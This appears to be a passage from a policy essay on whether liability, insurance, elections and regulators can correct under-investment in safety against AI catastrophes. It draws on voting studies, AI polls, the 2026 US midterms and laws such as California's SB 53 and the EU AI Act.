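Suppose a kind of carelessness causes a thousand small incidents for every $10 trillion catastrophe. If courts awarded $10 billion in damages for each small incident, the awards would, on average, add up to the full cost of the catastrophe before it happened. A company worth $1 trillion could pay up to a hundred such awards, so it would have a strong reason to change its methods after the first few. Because the company would pay these awards earlier than damages for the catastrophe itself, a high discount rate would reduce their deterrent effect less.

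A court would need to know how many near misses to expect for each catastrophe, which nobody knows. It would also have to depart from current American law, because the Supreme Court has indicated that punitive damages should rarely reach ten times the compensation for actual harm. If Hugging Face's losses were $5 million, punitive damages would normally stay below $50 million.

Developers would also have more reason to hide near misses, which OpenAI already appears to have reported selectively. And the approach can deter only disasters that follow smaller failures, because without those, courts would have no earlier case to judge.

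### What insurers can add

An insurer has a financial reason to estimate risks correctly because it loses money when it charges too little. Suppose a developer buys $10 billion of cover against an accident with a 1 percent yearly chance. The premium would be about $100 million a year plus the insurer's costs and profit. If better safeguards halved the risk, the developer would save $50 million a year, starting at the next renewal. Insurance can therefore correct for both impatience and optimism, at least up to the policy's limit.

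Insurers have been moving away from this role. Guerreiro and colleagues cite efforts by major insurers to exclude AI-related liabilities from corporate policies, which they see as a sign of how uncertain and disputed the risks are. Insurers have little claims history from which to calculate premiums. They also rely on most customers not having an accident in the same year, but a flaw in one widely used model could cause losses for thousands of policyholders at once.

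Exclusions might still improve safety indirectly. A company that can no longer insure itself against its chatbot's mistakes has to pay for them, so it has more reason to choose a safer model or demand that the developer share the liability. In Tsoy's model, a higher cost of accidents leads to more spending on safety. But this would again mostly reduce the frequent, visible errors that customers already care about.

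A government could make developers buy insurance before they release a model, and Guerreiro and colleagues list this among the measures that work better than damages when liability is limited. Insurers would have to be willing to sell policies with large cover. A developer worth $1 trillion with a $10 billion policy could still leave other people to bear nearly $9 trillion of a $10 trillion loss.

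## Whether elections can correct under-investment

The people who would bear that $9 trillion can vote for officials who make every developer test its models before release, fine those that refuse and pay for research that no company would fund. Electoral discipline is this pressure from voters on office-holders, which reaches companies through laws and enforcement. Unlike a lawsuit, it can work before an accident happens and even if the developer could never pay for the damage.

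### Why voters might do better than shareholders

A national government counts far more of the harm from a catastrophe than a company does. The United States produces about a quarter of the world's output. Suppose it would bear a quarter of the $10 trillion harm in the earlier example, ten years from now, and its government ignored harm abroad. At a 2 percent discount rate, the government would want $5.3 billion spent on safety, while the developer in that example would spend $0.9 billion. The government's discount rate matters much less than the share of the harm it counts. Even at 7 percent, the higher of the two official American rates, it would want $4.8 billion spent.

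A law also delays a developer's rivals, at least those in the same country, so a developer loses less by obeying it than by slowing down alone. Voters can make this work without studying AI, as long as they notice which candidates take the danger seriously and prefer them. Politicians who expect voters to do this will act before the election.

The first argument that elections cannot correct under-investment is that terms are short. Members of the US House face voters every two years, and presidents serve four-year terms. Officials who care only about the next election give no weight to a harm five years away, whatever discount rate their government's manuals prescribe.

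Voters also can't easily see whether prevention is working. Suppose a law cuts the yearly chance of a disaster from 2 percent to 1 percent. Over a four-year term, the chance that nothing happens is 96 percent with the law and 92 percent without it. A voter who began by thinking there was a 50 percent chance that the law worked would raise that to only 51 percent after four years without a disaster, and hardly anyone would change their vote over so small a difference.

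People not yet born cannot vote. In Jones's model, counting one more generation was enough to justify safety spending at a 1 percent risk. Present voters may care about that generation, but elections do not require them to.

### Whether voters reward prevention

Natural disasters offer a test, because governments can spend money before or after them. In *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, Healy and Malhotra (2009) matched federal disaster spending with votes across American counties in the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004. They compared each county with itself over time and removed the effect of national swings. If a county received $10 per person in relief instead of $1 in the three years before an election, the president's party gained about 0.8 percentage points there. Spending on preparedness, such as flood control, made no detectable difference.

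Government spending was consistent with these incentives. From 1985 to 2004, the US federal government spent about $3 billion a year on disaster relief and $195 million a year on preparedness. Yet Healy and Malhotra estimate that a dollar spent on preparedness prevented $7.37 of damage in a single election cycle, and about $15 in total if later benefits are discounted at 4 percent a year and the defences depreciate at 6 percent a year. The estimate is imprecise, since the usual confidence interval for the one-cycle figure runs from about $1.60 to $13, and an additional project might prevent less damage per dollar than the average one.

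A high discount rate can't easily explain why voters passed up such a good investment. By the same formula, a dollar spent on preparedness is worth about $11 to someone who discounts at 7 percent and $2.80 at 30 percent. A voter who knew these figures would need a rate of about 60 percent to think the dollar was not worth spending.

Healy and Malhotra's checks also count against short-sightedness as the explanation, despite the word "myopic" in their title. When they looked only at spending in the year before an election, the results barely changed. Voters gave no credit even for preparedness projects that began and ended within one presidential term. Their response depended on who received the money. They rewarded payments to individuals, such as farmers who had lost crops, but not relief that paid for shared needs like clearing debris. Safer AI is also a shared benefit, so a politician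 might get no credit for it even if the benefit came within months.

Gilens, Mendelberg and Short (2024), in *The Politics of Disaster Prevention*, object that voters may support disaster prevention even if they don't reward it at the polls. They surveyed 2,932 American adults in 2021 and 2,104 in 2023, using weighted panels instead of random samples. In the first survey, 69 percent wanted the government to put prevention before relief and 20 percent wanted the reverse. Majorities of Republicans and of people with little trust in government also wanted prevention to come first.

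They also asked people to rate imaginary governors running for re-election, and told them that any extra spending had required higher taxes and cuts elsewhere. Spending more on prevention won a governor 3.3 times as much support as spending more on relief. The share who would "definitely" vote for the governor rose by 9.9 percentage points for prevention and 1.5 points for relief.

People can easily reward a hypothetical governor, so Gilens and colleagues also looked at real votes. They found 11 general-election referendums since 1990 in which state legislatures had asked voters to approve disaster preparedness measures. Voters approved 82 percent of them, compared with 75 percent of such referendums on all subjects. This is reassuring but weak evidence, because if one more of the 11 had failed, the approval rate would have been 73 percent.

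The two studies are compatible if voters want prevention but rarely find out who provided it. A survey tells respondents what the governor did, whereas news coverage often shows relief trucks after a flood but rarely a levee that held. Politicians may add to the problem by misjudging their voters. The 2035 Initiative's *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief*, a brief based on research by Anderson, DeLeo and Taylor, reports that legislators typically think the public cares more about help after a disaster. If voters mainly lack information about prevention, publishing test results and near misses might do more to help them hold politicians accountable on AI than urging them to think about 2040 would.

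### Impatience or distrust

Voters value distant benefits less, but perhaps not because they are impatient. In *Does Timing Matter?*, a nationally representative online survey, Jacobs and Matthews described a hypothetical reform of Social Security, the American public pension system, that had both costs and benefits. They varied when the benefits would arrive, and support was weaker when the benefits were further away.

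Jacobs and Matthews (2012), in *Why do citizens discount the future?*, traced much of this discounting to two doubts. People were unsure that a policy would work as intended over a long period, and they were unsure that later politicians would stick to it. The study found little sign of impatience. Jacobs and Matthews wrote on Good Authority, a political science site, that the problem was less a lack of concern for the long run than a lack of trust in politicians' promises about it.

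Distrust can look like a high discount rate. Suppose a voter discounts at 2 percent a year and sees a 10 percent chance each year that a later government will cancel a programme. To this voter, a benefit due in ten years keeps 29 percent of its value, compared with 82 percent if the programme were certain to last. An observer who ignored the risk of cancellation would infer a discount rate of about 13 percent. Because this voter is already patient, making the programme harder to cancel would increase their support, but urging patience would not.

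*Policy Attitudes in Institutional Context* (Jacobs and Matthews, 2017) develops that point into a theory that support for costly public investments depends on whether institutions make the promised benefits believable. Later experiments have not always found that political trust matters, so this part of the explanation is less certain than the finding that people prefer earlier benefits.

Self-interest seems to explain little of that preference. *Policy Discounting Across and Beyond the Lifespan* reports a pre-registered experiment (2023) with 2,405 people, who preferred policies that paid off sooner but did not especially favor benefits that would arrive within their own lifetimes. This suggests that voters still care about what happens after their deaths, which is encouraging for people not yet born.

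### What Americans want from AI

American polls show wide support for caution. Gallup (2025), in *Reward, Risk, and Regulation*, asked 3,128 adults in April and May 2025 to choose between two priorities. Eighty percent wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly, and 9 percent wanted faster development even with fewer rules. Because the question combined safety with data security, some of the 80 percent may have been thinking mainly of data security. Pew Research Center (2025), in *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society*, surveyed 5,023 adults in June 2025. Half were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, and 10 percent were more excited than concerned.

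In an NBC exit poll for the midterm elections of 3 November 2026, two-thirds of voters said AI would do society more harm than good, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*. In the same poll, 23 percent said AI's effect on their vote for Congress was "crucial" and 33 percent said it was "major", according to Nazzaro and Frazin's *Voters fiercely reject data centers*, which also reports that 76 percent would oppose a new data centre in their community.

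These figures overstate how much voters care about dangerous models. Nazzaro and Frazin say the question was about data centres, while The Free Press Journal's *How Backlash Against AI Data Centers Has Swayed The US Midterm Elections* says it covered AI and data centres together. A voter could have called the subject crucial because of electricity prices. Other issues also came first nationally, namely the economy, the price of petrol, corruption and the state of democracy. In a Marquette poll of Wisconsin voters, data centres ranked below the cost of living, immigration and the economy.

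A wish for slower AI also does not show that a person has a low discount rate. Consider a household that expects a nearby data centre to add $200 a year to its power bill for ten years. The present value is about $1,800 at 2 percent and $620 at 30 percent, so the household has a reason to object at either rate. Someone who fears losing a job next year may want a slowdown without thinking about the 2040s, and a very patient person may want AI sooner because they expect it to cure diseases and think the danger is small. To measure the public's discount rate for AI harms, a pollster would have to hold the harm and its probability fixed and vary only the date, which none of these polls did.

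### Money and votes in the 2026 midterms

Two networks of super PACs fought over AI policy in 2026. Super PACs may spend unlimited sums on elections as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. Leading the Future wanted light federal regulation. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, says that the network's money came from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and from OpenAI investors. Public First wanted stricter rules, and its donors included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Anthropic gave millions to a non-profit linked to Public First, on condition that none of the money went to elections.

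| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Light federal regulation | Stricter regulation |
| Spending | At least $54 million | More than $63 million |
| Candidates for Congress backed | 48 | 17 |
| Candidates elected | 41 (two races still uncalled) | 10 |

A group can win almost every race by giving money to candidates who would have won anyway, so the industry's higher success rate in NDTV Profit's totals (85 percent against 59 percent) may not show that its money changed results. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White 2026) illustrates this with Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC and the model for the AI groups. Fairshake won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favourite, and 10 of the 18 that were competitive.

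Leading the Future's riskier bets mostly failed. Its largest in the general election was on Darline Graham, a Republican senator in South Carolina, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). Published totals for that race range from $4.1 million to $4.8 million. She lost, though Donald Trump had carried the state by 18 points two years earlier. The Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’* lists two more defeats, in North Carolina and Montana.

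The industry's best-known success came earlier, in a June Democratic primary in New York. Alex Bores, who wrote the state's AI safety law, lost after Leading the Future spent $8 million against him. Money alone is a poor explanation for his defeat, because Public First spent $15 million supporting him. Still, other politicians could easily conclude that regulating AI ends careers. The fight also hurt the winning side, as OpenAI's employees protested and Brockman withdrew a planned donation of $25 million.

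After that, both networks mostly avoided close races. Sledge found that by late October only 5 percent of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler (2026), in *Dems made Big Tech a foil*, also write that both groups largely retreated from most general elections. So those races were rarely decided by the industry's money competing with the safety groups' money.

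According to PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026), Democrats who campaigned against data centres ended long Republican control of the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia. But Democrats did well almost everywhere in the midterms, including in places where AI was hardly mentioned. To isolate the effect of AI, researchers would need to compare swings in otherwise similar districts where candidates did and didn't campaign on it.

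Local ballot measures give clearer evidence because they put one question to voters without a party label. The Free Press Journal reports 41 measures to restrict data centres in ten states. Voters sided against the industry in all but one, in Harwood, North Dakota. Other trackers give different totals. Campaigners choose places where they expect to win, so the margin overstates national opposition, but such a lopsided result still shows that voters will act on AI when the harms are local.

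Texas shows how quickly politicians can respond to voters. In 2025 Governor Greg Abbott said the state would be the "epicenter of AI development". As opposition grew in 2026, he announced that Texas would stop issuing new permits for data centres. No law or court had forced him to do this, but he expected to lose votes in November otherwise. He still lost, to an opponent who called the pause one "in name only".

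Here, elections discipline politicians over electricity, land and jobs. Voters would not necessarily punish a governor who let a developer skip its tests for biological weapons, because the public cannot see those tests as it can see a data centre. A moratorium on data centres may slow the growth of computing power, but analysts quoted by The Free Press Journal think projects might move to other states. A moratorium also would not require developers to spend anything on safety.

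A few candidates did talk about larger dangers. Senator Jon Ossoff of Georgia, who won easily, accused technology billionaires in his victory speech of building bunkers while they warn that their own products could cause human extinction. The next House will also include Scott Wiener, who wrote California's main AI safety law, and Manny Rutinel, who helped write Colorado's AI law. Public First helped elect both.

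The sums were small for the industry. Leading the Future's $54 million would have covered Anthropic's computing for about a day in the first half of 2026. Spending $54 million to fight a rule that would cost developers $5 billion pays off if it lowers the rule's chance of adoption by just over one percentage point. Voters who would gain from the rule are numerous and scattered, and none has a comparable reason to spend.

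However, politicians do not always side with the donors who back them. Leading the Future spent more than $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, the incoming governor of Florida, who then supported state AI rules that its funders opposed. Ben McAdams of Utah, another of its main beneficiaries, called for federal guardrails. Alex Jacquez, a former adviser to President Biden, told NDTV Profit that members of Congress would now be much more afraid of voters than of the industry's spending.

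### From votes to binding law

Politicians' fear of voters changes a developer's spending only when it leads to a rule the developer must follow. California was the first state to adopt such a rule. In 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed Wiener's original bill, SB 1047, which would have required safeguards and outside audits. A milder successor, SB 53, took effect in January 2026, nearly two years after Wiener introduced the first bill. It requires large developers to publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks and to report serious incidents to the state.

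SB 53 sets no minimum for safety spending. A developer that promises expensive tests must now carry them out, but it can promise less, or rewrite its plan and publish its reasons. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, about what Anthropic spent on computing every 30 minutes in the first half of 2026.

New York's RAISE Act, which Bores wrote, imposes similar duties and gives developers 72 hours to report an incident. The legislature passed it in June 2025. Before signing it, Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes that cut the maximum fine for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026). Illinois's SB 315 goes further by requiring outside audits at the developer's expense, but only from 2028.

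The European Union's AI Act comes closest to compelling safety spending. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models must test them, reduce serious risks and secure them against theft. These duties began in August 2025, and since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce them with fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover. For Anthropic, at its revenue in the third quarter of 2026, the maximum fine would be about $2 billion, nearly four times the most it could have spent on computing for safety research in the first half of the year. A fine that large could change a developer's budget, but it is uncertain whether the Commission will impose one. The Commission gained the power to do so more than five years after the Act was first proposed.

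Legislators can also delay a law's deadlines after passing it. In July 2026 the EU postponed the Act's separate duties for high-risk uses, such as software that screens job applicants, to December 2027 and August 2028, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* in the National Law Review.

The federal government has relied on promises. On 29 September 2026, Trump and the heads of six technology companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (Associated Press, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, 2026). It calls for internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee at each company. These measures would cost money if the companies did them properly, but no court can make the companies carry them out.

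| Measure | Does it compel safety spending? | When it binds |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Indirectly, by holding developers to their own plans | January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Indirectly, in much the same way | January 2027 |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Yes, for outside audits | Audits from 2028 |
| EU AI Act, rules for the most capable models | Yes, for testing and reducing risks, with no minimum budget | Duties from August 2025, fines from August 2026 |
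| White House accord | No | Never, in law |

Delays like these matter a great deal if the danger is close. Suppose a disaster has a 5 percent chance of happening in each of the next five years, and a law would halve that yearly chance once developers had to comply. If they had to comply immediately, the five-year risk would fall from 23 percent to 12 percent. If they had to comply only after two years, it would fall to 16 percent, and if only after four years, to 21 percent.

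The midterms are unlikely to produce a strong federal law quickly. A bill normally needs 60 votes in the Senate, as Leading the Future's spokesman pointed out after the election. It also needs either the signature of President Trump, who has vowed never to "stifle" AI, or a two-thirds vote in both chambers to override his veto. His term runs until January 2029. If AI advances as fast as OpenAI and Amodei expect, the voters who chose caution in 2026 could get a federal law only after the period they were worried about.

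State legislatures can move faster, and the new House can hold hearings and issue subpoenas without the president. These could expose incidents that developers have kept to themselves, though they would not compel any spending. The disclosure laws in California and New York also help expose incidents. If voters fail to reward prevention mainly because they never hear about it, regular incident reports would give them something to judge and might make the next law easier to pass.

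### Regulators beyond the reach of the next election

A legislature can lengthen the government's horizon by setting the aim itself and giving commissioners the power to approve or block models. The commissioners serve long, overlapping terms, and nobody can dismiss them for an unpopular ruling. Governors of the US Federal Reserve serve terms of up to 14 years, and members of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission serve five. A commissioner with four years left has a personal reason to worry about a harm three years away, which a representative facing re-election next autumn may lack.

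Independence could also reduce the distrust that Jacobs and Matthews found. If handing the programme in the earlier example to an independent body cut the yearly chance of cancellation from 10 to 2 percent, the benefit would be worth 67 percent of its full value to the voter instead of 29 percent. People might accept costs today that they would refuse if the promise came from a politician. A specialist agency can update its tests as models change, without a new statute, and can examine commercial secrets that a developer would not show to a parliamentary committee.

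The drawback is that voters lose control over a choice that is partly about values. In the economic models described earlier, the acceptable risk of extinction ranges from below 1 percent to more than 50 percent, depending on the value of a life, the weight given to future people and the hope of medical cures. Experts can narrow the estimates of danger, but their expertise cannot settle how many years of delayed cures a given reduction in risk is worth. If commissioners got that wrong, voters could not quickly replace them.

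Commissioners would probably be biased towards delay, because they would take the blame for a disaster caused by a model they had approved, while few patients would know that an earlier approval might have saved them. Some people will think this bias healthy for a technology that might kill everyone, but the agency could partly offset it by publishing an estimate of the benefits lost to each delay.

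The opposite failure is just as plausible. The people who best understand frontier models work for the developers and often own valuable shares. A regulator could recruit few of them, and those it did recruit might expect to return to the industry. If an agency came to share the industry's views, its independence would protect it from voters who wanted it to be stricter.

Independence is also less secure in practice than in law. In 2025 Trump dismissed two members of the Federal Trade Commission, which Congress had designed to be independent of the president. Commissioners who expect the same treatment will consider the president's horizon instead of their own.

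A legislature could make the value judgements itself, deciding in public how much risk is tolerable and what discount rate to apply, and leave an agency to judge whether a particular model meets that standard. Elected members could overrule the agency, but only by a recorded vote, so that voters would know whom to blame. The standard would still reflect the interests of people who can vote now, unless those voters chose to have the agency also count the interests of people who can't.
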